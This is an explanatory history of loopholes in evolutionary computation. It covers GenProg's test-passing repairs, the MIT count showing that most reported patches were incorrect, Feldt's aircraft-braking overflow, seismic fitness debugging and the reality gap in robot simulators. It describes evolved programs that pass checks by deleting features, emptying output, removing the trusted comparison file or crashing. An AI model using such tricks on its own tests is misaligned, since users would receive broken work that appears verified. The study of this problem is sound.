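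### Results that other people recognised

Some surprises led to publications because someone outside the experiment noticed them. For example, reviewers of a paper by Dusan Misevic, Ofria and Lenski on sexual reproduction in Avida pointed out that some of the data fell into two clusters. The team investigated and found that the organisms in one group had genomes of about 50 instructions, like their ancestor, while those in the other had about twice as many.

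The doubling came from a mutation in the copying loop. Normally an organism copied one instruction, checked whether it had reached the end of its genome, and repeated. In some organisms, a mutation had added a second copy instruction to the loop, so they checked only after every two. This made no difference if the genome had an even number of instructions. But if it had an odd number, say 51, the organism checked after 50 and after 52 and missed the end. Avida's genomes are circular, so it carried on from the beginning and did not land on the end at a check until it had copied 102 instructions, or two full genomes. Nobody had designed Avida to duplicate genomes, although something similar happens in living things.

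Carole Knibbe published one of her findings only after a chance meeting. During her doctorate she had helped to develop Aevol, another program for simulating evolution, to study the order of genes, but her results on gene order had not held up statistically. In a corridor she met the bioinformatician Laurent Duret and told him that her only clear result was that genomes ended up smaller when mutation rates were higher, in both the coding and the non-coding parts, which she described as trivial. Duret answered that the non-coding part was "a scoop". Theory predicted the effect for coding DNA, but no model had predicted it for non-coding DNA. Knibbe and her colleagues published the finding in 2007, and it led to a general mathematical model of genome size.

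Antoine Frénoy was a master's student when he nearly set aside a result from the same program. He and his colleagues were studying cooperation, using organisms that could secrete a molecule that benefited all their neighbours but put the organism making it at a disadvantage. The researchers first kept the disadvantage small so that secretion would evolve, then increased it to see whether secretion would disappear. Most populations quickly lost all their secretion genes. A few kept them, and did so consistently when the team reran the second stage from the same starting population, which ruled out luck.

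Frénoy went through the genomes of these populations by hand. The surviving secretion genes often overlapped with genes that the organism needed for its metabolism. Cells and Aevol both read DNA in groups of letters, so one stretch can encode different genes if reading starts one letter later or runs along the opposite strand. Natural selection could not easily remove the secretion genes, because a mutation that disabled one was likely to damage a vital gene too and do the organism more harm than good.

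He had never heard of overlapping genes, and thought he was probably seeing an uninteresting quirk of the software. When he presented the work at a lab meeting, his colleagues told him that such genes exist in nature and that biologists did not fully understand how selection acts on them. Frénoy, François Taddei and Misevic published the study in 2013 as "Genetic architecture promotes the evolution and maintenance of cooperation". If his colleagues hadn't known about overlapping genes either, the populations that kept their secretion genes might have become another odd story about a simulator.

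## GenProg: loopholes told in a keynote, then counted by critics

GenProg is a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. In 2013, Westley Weimer, a computer scientist then at the University of Virginia who helped create GenProg, told a conference audience about its loopholes. Two years later, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) counted how many of GenProg's published repairs really worked. The group could do this because Weimer and his collaborators had put their patches, tests and code online.

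### Evolving a repair

GenProg is a form of genetic programming, an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are computer programs. It starts from a program that mostly works but has a known bug. The user supplies some positive tests, which the program already passes and which represent what it must go on doing, and at least one negative test, which it fails because of the bug. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009), scored each candidate by

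$$F = n_{+} + 10\,n_{-},$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of positive and negative tests that it passes. The search stops at the first candidate that passes them all.

GenProg changes a program by deleting statements, swapping them, or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the program, and never writes new code. The idea is that a program missing a check in one place probably has a similar check somewhere else. GenProg concentrates on statements that run during the negative test but not during the positive ones. Once it finds a repair, it removes every edit that the tests don't require. In 2009 each candidate was a complete altered program. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues stored only each candidate's edits, because dozens of copies of a large program would not fit in memory.

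*A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* (Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) uses as an example the bug that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on 31 December 2008. The faulty code worked out the year from a count of days, subtracting one year's worth at a time as long as more than 365 remained. On the last day of a leap year, exactly 366 remained, so the loop kept running. But the code subtracted 366 only if the count was higher than 366, so the count stayed the same and the loop never ended.

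With five positive and two negative tests, the faulty program scored 5 out of a possible 25. In the first generation, one candidate gained two pieces of copied code that subtracted 366. It passed one negative test but only one positive test, for a score of 11, so it survived. In the sixth generation, further changes raised the score to 25. The trimmed repair correctly subtracted 366 days in a leap year whether or not the count was higher than 366.

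### The stories in the keynote

Weimer labelled the lessons from GenProg "the fun part" in the outline of his 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. He gave the talk at a symposium on search-based software engineering, which uses methods such as evolutionary algorithms to write and test software. He compared automated repair to a whiny child who gets into the bathtub as told and then points out that nobody said anything about washing.

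His first story comes from what he called GenProg's first day. A small web server, nullhttpd, had a bug that attackers could exploit remotely. The bug was in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as a completed form. The team supplied five tests of ordinary behaviour, such as fetching a page, but none of them used POST. GenProg removed the POST function. Under the 2009 scoring, a server without POST would get the maximum of 15 points, five for passing the ordinary tests and ten for blocking the attack. A sixth test that used POST would raise the maximum to 16 and leave that server at 15. With the sixth test, Weimer reported, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

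MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, meaning that its items satisfied

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n.$$

GenProg's version always returned an empty output, which passed the tests because it contained no items in the wrong order. The tests should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

In another story, GenProg was repairing programs in compiled form. The tests compared a program's output file with a file of trusted output, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the trusted file and output nothing. Presumably the test script treated a missing file as an empty one and found no difference. Unlike the sorting program, this one passed by changing what the test compared its output with.

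To catch endless loops, the team limited how much processor time a candidate could use, but some candidates slept forever, which uses almost none. Weimer doesn't claim that these programs passed their tests, so they may only have held up the search. Other candidates killed the shell that had started them, or used up memory until Linux began shutting down processes, sometimes including GenProg itself. Some sent the developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the team was renting, warned the team about spam.

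Weimer also described a fault in the tests for PHP, a programming language for websites. GenProg's test harness and PHP's own used different rules to interpret the number that Unix returns when a program ends, so a version of PHP that always crashed could count as passing.

Drawing on these stories, he advised researchers to check, before using a test for automated repair, whether it could be passed by an empty program, one that never stops, or one that always crashes. He also proposed that the quality of a repair is limited by the repair technique or the test suite, whichever is worse.

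### What had already been printed

The symposium's proceedings contain only a short abstract of the talk by Weimer (2013). In it, Weimer promised "a frank discussion of mistakes made", time permitting, but did not describe any of them.

One of the stories had been in print for four years by then. In their 2009 paper, Weimer and colleagues repaired nullhttpd using six positive tests, then ran GenProg again without the POST test to see how much the tests mattered. The second repair made the server answer every POST request with an error message, which they judged "not unreasonable" as a quick fix. They also reported that GenProg had repaired a program for tidying source code by removing its handling of one kind of comment, and a Tetris game by making it ignore players' saved preferences. They concluded that their technique "aggressively prunes functionality" unless tests protect it.

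Of the three classes set out earlier, this comes closest to a loophole published as a finding, since one stated aim of the experiments was to understand how tests affect repair quality. The run without the POST test was a planned experiment in the 2009 account but a mistake from the first day in the 2013 account. Both may be true if the mistake gave the team the idea for the experiment. In that case, readers of the paper would have learned what happened in the run but not that it had surprised anyone.

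The 2009 paper also has a warning much like Karl Sims's. Weimer and colleagues recommended running candidates in a sealed-off environment because a program that removes a temporary file "may in theory" evolve into one that deletes every file on the system. They gave no real example of this hazard, although the deleted trusted file was one. Forrest and colleagues' paper of the same year described no loopholes and left open the question of how evolved repairs compare with human ones.

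The story of the trusted file would have fitted best in Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, which is about repairing compiled programs. They did write that some candidates ignored the usual signals to stop, and they left out two of the earlier test programs because their set-up could not contain the variants safely. But they mentioned neither this story nor the one about the sleeping programs. Weimer gave no date for either, so both may have happened after 2010.

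Schulte and colleagues acknowledged that GenProg could damage behaviour that no test protected, but added that this "has not been a problem in practice". That is hard to reconcile with the 2009 paper, also co-written by Forrest and Weimer, which reported repairs that lost features because no test protected them.

None of these papers contains the stories of the empty sorting output, the deleted file or the sleeping programs. The slides are the main contemporary record of these stories. A participant wrote the slides while the project was still running, so they are better evidence than a recollection decades later. But they are very brief, and a researcher searching the literature would find only the abstract.

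### Fifty-five bugs out of 105

GenProg was best known for a different result, which Le Goues and colleagues put in the subtitle of their 2012 paper, "Fixing 55 out of 105 Bugs for $8 Each". They searched the histories of eight widely used open-source programs, totaling 5.1 million lines of code, for changes that made a program pass a test it had failed. This gave them 105 bugs that developers had thought worth fixing, with 10,193 tests. GenProg found a patch that passed the tests for 55 of the bugs. The whole experiment cost $403 in rented computing time, or $7.32 for each success.

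When Le Goues and colleagues let every run continue to the end, they got 318 different patches for the 55 bugs. They compared two of these with the human repairs and left a wider study of quality for later. Even so, they wrote in their summary that GenProg's repairs were "often functionally equivalent to the human patches". They did say developers would have to check each patch before using it.

By then, Weimer and colleagues had received a distinguished-paper award, a best-paper award and the gold medal in an annual competition for evolved results that rival human ones, all for the 2009 work. Forrest, Le Goues and colleagues told the competition's judges that they had not yet studied repair quality systematically. But in their presentation, *Fixing software bugs in 10 minutes or less using evolutionary computation*, they reported sending 100,000 randomly generated requests to repaired web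 servers without detecting any new errors. The servers also handled a sample of normal requests correctly. Random requests are good at revealing crashes, but they would probably not reveal that a rarely used feature was missing.

### How many of the repairs were correct

Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard of MIT examined patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). RSRepair makes similar edits to GenProg but searches at random, and AE tries to avoid testing patches that are equivalent to each other.

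They applied each patch, rebuilt the program, ran it on the inputs from the original tests and compared its output with the correct output. If all the outputs were right, they called the patch plausible. They then examined each plausible patch and called it correct if it fixed the bug. For each plausible patch they judged incorrect, they wrote a new test that it failed.

| System | Bugs reported fixed | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs with a correct patch |
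|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 |

GenProg had therefore fixed two bugs, while the 2012 paper reported 55. On those figures, the $403 bought at most two correct repairs, at about $200 each.

The biggest loss came at the first step. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of GenProg's patches gave the right output even on the tests they had supposedly passed. All 37 bugs were in PHP or libtiff, an image-handling library. These two programs accounted for 45 of the 55 reported fixes, and only 8 of those 45 bugs had a plausible patch. In the other six programs, all ten bugs that GenProg had reportedly fixed had a plausible patch.

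For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not that the image it produced was correct. As Qi and colleagues understood it, libtiff's own developers had written these scripts. People trying to make a program work can manage with such tests because they would notice if the images were wrong.

The PHP fault was the one Weimer had described in his keynote. When a program ends normally with exit code $c$, Unix returns the status $s = 256c$, where $c = 0$ means success. If the program crashes, the number of the signal that killed it goes in the lowest bits of $s$ instead. GenProg's harness discarded the lowest eight bits,

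$$r = \lfloor s/256 \rfloor,$$

and accepted the patch if $r$ was 0. A test that failed in the ordinary way, with $c = 1$, gave $r = 1$, and the harness rejected the patch. On Linux, the usual crash from a memory error is signal 11, which gives $r = 0$, so the harness accepted it. To make things worse, the script that ran each PHP test was itself written in PHP, and the harness ran it with the patched version. A bad patch could therefore break the script that was supposed to detect it.

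By 2013, Weimer knew that some PHP patches had passed by crashing. His audience heard about this as an odd technical mix-up. His slides do not mention that it had affected the 2012 results, including the project's best-known number, and he may have believed that it hadn't.

### Patches that deleted the feature with the bug

Faults in the test set-up explain the patches that weren't plausible. But 105 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were also incorrect, and Weimer's explanation for nullhttpd applies to most of these. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 were equivalent to a single deletion, which could mean removing one statement or block of code, or inserting a command that exits a function or the program early. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that revealed the bug, so GenProg could pass every test by removing the feature.

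Some of the deletions did serious damage. In libtiff, GenProg removed a faulty check against overly large numbers, which brought back an old security hole that could let an attacker run code on the machine. The patches for gzip, a compression program, left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

Qi and colleagues also tried Weimer's remedy of adding more tests. They corrected the test set-up, added the tests that had exposed the bad patches, and repeated every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all incorrect. They then wrote another test for each of these two bugs and ran GenProg again, and it found no patches.

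They suggested two reasons. First, GenProg can only rearrange code that a program already contains, so for most of these bugs there may have been no correct patch for it to find. Second, most of the bugs had a single negative test, so the faulty program already passed every other test and the score could not guide the search by rewarding partial success. The Zune bug was easier in this respect because it had two negative tests, and a candidate could be rewarded for passing one of them.

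Qi and colleagues also rechecked the 11 bugs in the two prize-winning 2009 papers and judged that GenProg had correctly repaired only two, both in example programs of fewer than 30 lines, one of them the Zune code. The nullhttpd server has more than 5,000 lines, so they must have counted its repair as incorrect. Weimer, by contrast, called the repair with the sixth test high-quality, and the 2009 paper reported that it kept all the relevant functions.

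The critics weren't neutral. Rinard had helped to develop ClearView, another repair system, and he and Long were developing two more, SPR and Prophet. All three come out well in the paper. The results also rest mainly on one collection of bugs, and Qi and colleagues expected deletion to work less well where tests cover more of a program. But GenProg's own developers had chosen the collection to be representative, and the critics supplied a test that anyone could run for each plausible patch they judged wrong. Qi and colleagues thanked Weimer for commenting on a draft. They had also wanted to include a system called PAR, but could not obtain its patches despite repeated requests, so GenProg's developers took more criticism than PAR's partly because they had been more open.

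### Kali, a system that only deletes

If most plausible patches were deletions, a program that only deleted code should do about as well. Qi and colleagues built one, called Kali. It can remove a statement, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. It has no population and no mutation. It finds the statements most likely to be connected with the bug, tries these edits on them in a fixed order, and accepts a patch that gives correct output on all the tests.

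On the same 105 bugs, with the test set-up corrected, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Kali never had more than about 1,700 patches to try for any bug, and it usually found one within tens of minutes. Unlike GenProg, it didn't need someone to specify which source file to change.

Kali works as a control experiment. It matched GenProg without evolving anything, so the evolutionary part of GenProg seems to have added little on these bugs. The three correct patches show that deletion is sometimes the right repair. For two of them, the developers' own fix was to delete the same kind of code.

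Qi and colleagues did not recommend Kali for fixing software, but they thought its patches could help programmers, because the patches often pointed to the lines that the developers had later changed.

### The developers on when deletion is acceptable

According to Qi and colleagues, the maintainers of GenProg's bug collection knew about the errors in the test set-up in 2015 and were correcting them. They had already fixed the PHP crash fault, but the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

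Four years later, the 2009 paper won its conference's award for most influential paper. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) called their award talk *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*. The slides are online, but Le Goues, in *Talks and Misc Links*, mentions a "technical mishap" with the recording, so part of this account also relies on people who attended the talk.

Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller answer in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, though they do not discuss the 2015 counts. They accept that tests are always partial, so someone can always write a program that passes them but fails to do what its users need. Relying on tests alone was controversial at the time, they write, but it let GenProg work on ordinary software, which rarely has formal specifications. They think GenProg mattered mainly because it showed that a program could generate useful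 patches for real software at all.

They also think the way researchers now usually judge repairs, by comparing a patch with the one the developers wrote, is probably too strict. One of their examples is OpenLDAP, a program for looking up entries in directories, which attackers could disable with very large request tags. GenProg removed the faulty loop that checked such tags, which also stopped the program from accepting tags above 127. The developers' patch still allowed those, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so in practice the two patches behave identically.

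In the other example, GenProg closed a security hole in PHP's function for replacing text by deleting code, which also disabled replacements of a single character. The team replayed about 12,000 past PHP requests to a web server, and the share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. Le Goues and colleagues argue that losing a little-used feature may be acceptable if a vulnerability is severe and nobody is available to fix it.

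This is a good argument for judging each deletion by its consequences, but it doesn't justify the 55 repairs. Both examples come from separate experiments in which the team had information that the tests didn't supply (the number of tags in use and a record of real requests). GenProg didn't have this information and would have removed an important feature just as readily. A gzip that can't decompress ordinary files would fail even by this more lenient standard.

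### Overfitting as a research topic

Researchers in program repair now call this problem overfitting. A patch overfits if it passes the tests that guided the search but fails others that a correct program would pass. The term comes from statistics, where a model overfits if it matches the data used to build it but predicts new data badly.

Overfitting can be measured by holding some tests back during the search and running them on the finished patch. In 2015, the year of the MIT count, Edward Smith, Earl Barr, Le Goues and Yuriy Brun published a paper on overfitting in program repair called "Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?". Le Goues, one of GenProg's creators, was therefore among the first to study its main weakness in general terms. She and Brun also worked on SearchRepair, a system that looks for existing code to use in a repair. In their slides on it, *Repairing Programs with Semantic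 Code Search*, Ke, Stolee and colleagues presented patch quality as the problem to solve and asked how repairs perform on withheld tests.

Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury, in *Automated Program Repair* (2019), listed patch quality among the field's main technical challenges. According to the 2025 retrospective, researchers now evaluate repairs with withheld tests, automatically generated tests and many random inputs, and usually also compare them by hand with the developers' own fix. They also use tests to judge repairs written by language models, so the same weakness applies to those repairs.

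In the retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which developers debugged programs with and without suggested patches. The study is evidently *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024). Developers were much more likely to succeed with a correct suggestion than with only the tests. Overfitted suggestions made them less likely to succeed, but the harm was smaller than the benefit of a correct one. Eladawy and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and experienced developers in how the suggestions affected them.

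So whether such a tool helps overall depends on how many of its suggestions are correct. Among the GenProg patches in the 2012 results that passed all their tests, 21 were incorrect for every correct one. At that rate, the small harms could easily outweigh the occasional large benefit.

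## Loopholes published as findings: aircraft brakes, seismic data and robot simulators

In program repair, loopholes became a research topic at about the time that critics tallied the problems they had caused. Some researchers in other fields had begun studying them earlier. Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, encountered a faulty simulator and later proposed using evolution to find faults. A group interpreting underground surveys mentioned the debugging of fitness functions in a paper's title. Roboticists had been publishing warnings about simulators since the early 1990s, because a controller that relied on a simulator's mistakes could drive a real robot into a wall.

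### An aircraft stopped by a force of zero

Feldt wanted to evolve a computer program to control the brakes that stop aircraft on a runway. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable attached to tape on two drums, and the program sets how hard the brakes press on the drums.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Robert Feldt began evolving programs to brake aircraft in 1997 and expected to need many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The fault was in how it calculated the force when the aircraft's hook caught the cable. If the force was too large for the computer to store, the number could roll over to zero. The fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, so a program that braked with enormous force could get a perfect score.

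Rolling over is how whole numbers usually behave. A computer that stores a whole number $x$ in $n$ bits keeps only the remainder

$$x \bmod 2^n,$$

so with 16 bits it stores 65,536 as 0. But Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, and under the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, a number that is too large becomes "infinity". The simulator may have converted the force to a whole number at some stage. Another possibility is that a calculation with infinities gave the special value "not a number". Any test of whether that value exceeds a limit comes out false, so a check for excessive force would have found nothing wrong.

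It's also unclear how the aircraft stopped, since a force of zero would not slow it down. Perhaps the simulator used one value of the force to move the aircraft and another to score the stress. The 2018 account is first-hand, since Feldt co-wrote it, but it came two decades later. At least one of its details, that the brakes were on an aircraft carrier, doesn't match his papers.

### What Feldt printed at the time

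*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) is about fault tolerance. One way to make software reliable is to have several programs do the same job and take a majority vote, which works only if they don't all fail on the same input. Human teams tend to make similar mistakes, and employing several of them is expensive. Feldt proposed evolving the programs instead, and changing the settings between runs to make them differ.

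The scoring penalized programs for running past 335 metres, putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable or tape, slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 g, or exceeding the aircraft's structural limit. A perfect program would have a total penalty of zero. Feldt ran the system five times at each of 16 settings, evolving 1,000 programs for 200 generations in each run and keeping the best one. He then tested these 80 programs on 10,000 simulated landings. The best failed on 392 and the worst on 3,609, with an average of about 1,299.

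These figures give the 1997 story some indirect support. None of the 80 runs produced a faultless program in 200 generations, so Feldt was right to be suspicious of near-perfect results after a few generations.

But he does not mention the overflow in the paper. He only warns that it is "crucial that the evaluation environment is free from errors", because the environment is a single point of failure. This matters especially for voting, because if every program had evolved to exploit the same overflow, they would all have braked far too hard and the vote would have confirmed the mistake.

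The overflow is also missing from Feldt's 1999 paper on the same brakes and from the overview chapters of his 2002 thesis. An early written account would most likely be in the longer technical report to which the 1998 paper refers readers for details of the experiment. In the journal and workshop papers, at least, Feldt printed the warning but left out the incident, as Sims had done with his simulator bugs. By the three classes used so far, this is weaker than a loophole published in passing.

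### Using evolved programs to question the requirements

Feldt did publish a use for programs that fail as a finding. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) proposed evolving many programs at the start of a project, before anyone writes the real one, to learn which parts of the problem are hard and which requirements make them hard.

He had 400 braking programs by then, 25 for each setting. For an aircraft of mass $m$ and speed $v$, he defined the difficulty of a landing as the share of programs that failed on it:

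$$d(m,v) = \frac{\text{number of programs that fail}}{400}.$$

On a map, the difficulty was concentrated in three areas. With light, fast aircraft, the programs braked too hard for the pilot, probably because they did not estimate the aircraft's mass properly. With heavy, fast aircraft, some programs exceeded the limit on the hook and others failed to stop in time. The third area, between these two, was a row of separate clusters where the force on the hook was too high. Feldt traced the clusters to the specification, a US Air Force document that gave the hook limit only for certain combinations of mass and speed.

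He suggested taking such results back to the client and asking whether it really wanted a limit defined at a few points, or whether a smooth function of mass and speed would be better. Some programs were gentler on the pilot but more likely to overrun, and others were the reverse, so the client might also have to decide which requirement had priority.

In four million simulated landings, none of the 400 programs exceeded the limit on the cable. Feldt suggested that the cable might be stronger than necessary and that a cheaper one might do. Anyone who knew about the overflow might have wondered whether the simulator was again failing to record large forces. A rough calculation (not Feldt's) supports his explanation. Slowing the heaviest permitted aircraft, 25,000 kg, at the pilot's limit of 2.8 g takes about 687 kilonewtons. Once the two sides of the cable are nearly parallel, each carries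 half of that, or about 343 kilonewtons, which is below the limit of 360. A program that stayed within the pilot's limit would therefore usually have stayed within the cable's as well.

Feldt acknowledged weaknesses in the proposal. Someone has to write a simulator first, which may take more work than the knowledge is worth. What is difficult for evolved programs may also differ from what is difficult for human programmers. His own programs, for example, had no memory they could use freely, and the map might have been different if they had.

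### Searching for faults on purpose

By 2002 Feldt was using evolution to look for faults directly. His doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002), describes a workbench that searches for tests showing unfamiliar behaviour in a program under development. The developer decides whether the behaviour in each test is right, and these decisions guide the rest of the search. In a case study, a prototype for the programming language Ruby found faults in a piece of software and in its specification. Feldt had tried the prototype only on small problems.

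This approach is now called search-based software testing. In 1997, the evolving programs scored well by breaking a simulator that Feldt wanted to keep intact. A test generator, by contrast, is meant to cause failures, so its fitness function rewards inputs that come close to causing one.

Feldt's review of earlier work includes a particularly clear version by Nigel Tracey and colleagues. They started from a formal specification with a condition $P$ that the input must meet and a condition $Q$ that the output must then satisfy, and searched for an input $x$ to the program $f$ such that

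$$P(x) \ \text{is true and}\ Q(x, f(x)) \ \text{is false}.$$

Any such input proves that the program or the specification is wrong. They scored candidates by how close they came to violating $Q$, so the search could make progress before it found a fault. In a related study on a real safety-critical system, their method found inputs that made the software raise errors it should not have raised. Other groups in the review had evolved inputs to reach every branch of a program, including a 2,046-line autopilot program, or to find how long a program could take to run.

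Lehman and colleagues say that insights from the braking experiment led to Feldt's ideas about testing and requirements. They also say that his papers were later recognised as important early work in search-based software engineering, though by Feldt's own account several other groups were already evolving tests. Feldt would know where his ideas came from, but he did not say in print at the time that an overflow had played any part. In 1999 he argued from the 400 programs, and in his thesis he argued from the sturdiness of living things and a theory of how developers learn.

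### A seismic score with impossible winners

*Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999) is about the loophole itself. The team, which included the evolutionary computation specialist Marc Schoenauer, wanted to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions.

It is fairly easy to calculate the echoes that a known structure would produce, but much harder to work backwards. Suppose an echo returns to its starting point after two seconds. The reflecting layer could be 2 km down in rock that carries sound at 2 km per second, or 3 km down in rock that carries it at 3 km per second. A second microphone helps to tell these apart. For a flat layer at depth $d$, uniform rock with sound speed $v$, and a microphone at distance $x$ from the explosion, the echo arrives after

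$$t = \frac{\sqrt{4d^2 + x^2}}{v}.$$

At a distance of 3 km, this gives 2.5 seconds for the shallower layer and about 2.24 seconds for the deeper one.

The fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, based on how well the waves line up. Lehman and colleagues don't name it, but a common measure of this kind, called semblance, shows the principle. Shift each of $N$ recordings by the delay that a proposed structure predicts, and let $a_i$ be the signal in recording $i$ at the moment when the echo should arrive. Then

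$$S = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

$S$ is close to 1 if the structure is right, because the recordings match, and close to 0 if the predicted delays are wrong, because peaks fall on troughs.

Such a score measures how well a structure explains the timing of the echoes, but not whether the structure could exist. If the search could adjust only a depth and a speed, few wrong answers would line the waves up. But a search that can place many blocks of rock, each with its own shape and speed, can adjust the delay to each microphone almost separately.

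Mansanne's team probably had a similar experience. The team was delighted when evolution produced layouts with very high scores, and then an expert looked at them. The layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which nobody "having even the smallest experience in seismic data" could accept as a solution. Lehman and colleagues quote this verdict from the 1999 paper, so the failure and the expert's reaction had already been in print for 19 years when they did so.

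Mansanne and colleagues suggest using an evolutionary algorithm to find faults in the fitness function, as a programmer uses a debugger to find faults in code. The algorithm would run until the score was high, an expert would say what was wrong with the winner, and the researchers would add that objection to the score and run the algorithm again. This could work well on a criterion that experts already trust. A conventional search often starts from a geologist's reasonable guess and improves it by small steps, so it may never reach the absurd layouts that score even better, whereas a population that starts at random can reach them.

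This kind of debugging can show that a score is bad but not that a repaired one is good, as Krčah found when his second measure of jumping produced somersaults. It also needs an expert at every round, and any other powerful search method might expose the same flaws.

The seismic team wrote a paper about what had gone wrong, unlike William Punch's collaborators, who left the project after evolution stacked their carbon atoms. The paper is one of the four exceptions the 2018 collection cites, and the clearest case of a loophole published as a finding. But it appeared in the proceedings of a general symposium on intelligent systems, where a geologist relying on the same criterion would have been unlikely to see it.

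### Robots that relied on the wrong amount of noise

For robots, a test on the real machine takes the place of the expert's verdict. The reality gap is the loss of performance when behaviour evolved in a simulator is tried on a real robot. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones.

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether a careful simulator could do better. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight sensors for nearby objects and surrounding light. One of their evolutionary runs took 1,000 evaluations, each with two 20-second trials, which would have required about 11 hours of nonstop driving on a real robot. A simulated run took between 40 minutes and an hour.

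They measured how the real sensors and motors behaved, built equations to match, and then varied only the noise, the random error in the sensors and motors. One version of the simulator had no noise, another had the amount measured on the robot, and the third had twice that amount. In each version, they ran evolution five times for each of two tasks, producing neural networks that avoided obstacles in a small arena or drove towards a lamp. They then loaded the 30 resulting controllers onto the real Khepera and gave each one two scores out of ten, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely the real robot matched that behaviour.

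| Noise in simulator | Obstacles: behaviour | Obstacles: match | Lamp: behaviour | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured level had the best average score in every column, but each average covers only five controllers, and the researchers scored them by eye themselves. Their explanation of two individual failures is more convincing, because it shows how each failed controller depended on a fault in the simulator.

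The first controller evolved without noise. In simulation it drove round the arena indefinitely by turning exactly 90 degrees each time, which earned a high score. A real robot never turns by exactly the same amount twice. If each turn were off by a random 3 degrees or so, the typical error in direction after 25 turns would be

$$3^\circ \times \sqrt{25} = 15^\circ.$$

The network could not correct this, since it was blind on one side, and the Khepera ended up hitting things.

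The second controller evolved with double noise and relied on it. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were barely lit and neither signal reached the threshold. In the simulator, the extra noise pushed both signals over the threshold from time to time, and the robot moved forward. On the real Khepera this happened too rarely, so the robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. It scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for the match with reality, the lowest match score in the experiment.

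Too much noise was another inaccuracy in the simulation that a controller could exploit, so researchers could not simply add more to be safe.

Jakobi and colleagues also tried to stop one trick through the fitness function. For avoiding obstacles, they used

$$F = V\left(1 - \sqrt{D}\right),$$

where $V$ measures the total speed of the wheels and $D$ the overall difference between left and right. Left turns cancel right turns in $D$, so a robot that turns both ways should do better than one that always turns the same way. Even so, their table lists only two controllers out of 15 that turned both ways. Eight turned or looped in one direction, and five followed walls. The researchers marked these down for quality but did not discuss them as a failure of the score.

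They concluded that simulation could work for a simple robot in simple surroundings, but that accurate simulators would quickly become impractical as the robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

### Better noise, and predicting what will transfer

A simulator can get the relationship between sensor errors wrong, as well as the amount of noise. The standard method gave each sensor an independent error, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that for some types of sensor the errors rise and fall together. Controllers evolved with a mixture of shared and independent noise transferred better to reality.

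A short calculation (not Meeden's) suggests why this matters. If a controller averages $n$ sensors, each with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the noise in the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

If each sensor's noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of eight sensors has a standard deviation of $0.35\sigma$ when their noise is independent and $0.75\sigma$ when it has a correlation of 0.5. A controller that evolved to average its sensors in a simulator with independent noise would therefore get a far less steady reading in the real world, where the noise is correlated.

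Both remedies make the simulator harder to exploit, but researchers still have to work out what to correct. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, assume that the simulator will be wrong somewhere and design the search to account for the simulator's limits. In their transferability approach, researchers try some candidates on the real robot and compare the results with the simulation. A function then uses the differences to estimate, from a description of an untried candidate, how well the simulation matches reality for it.

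Suppose one walking controller scores 10 in simulation but has an estimated match with reality of only 20%, while another scores 8 with a match of 90%. A search based on fitness alone would select the first, but one that also counts transferability may keep the second, even if nobody knows which part of the simulated physics the first exploits.

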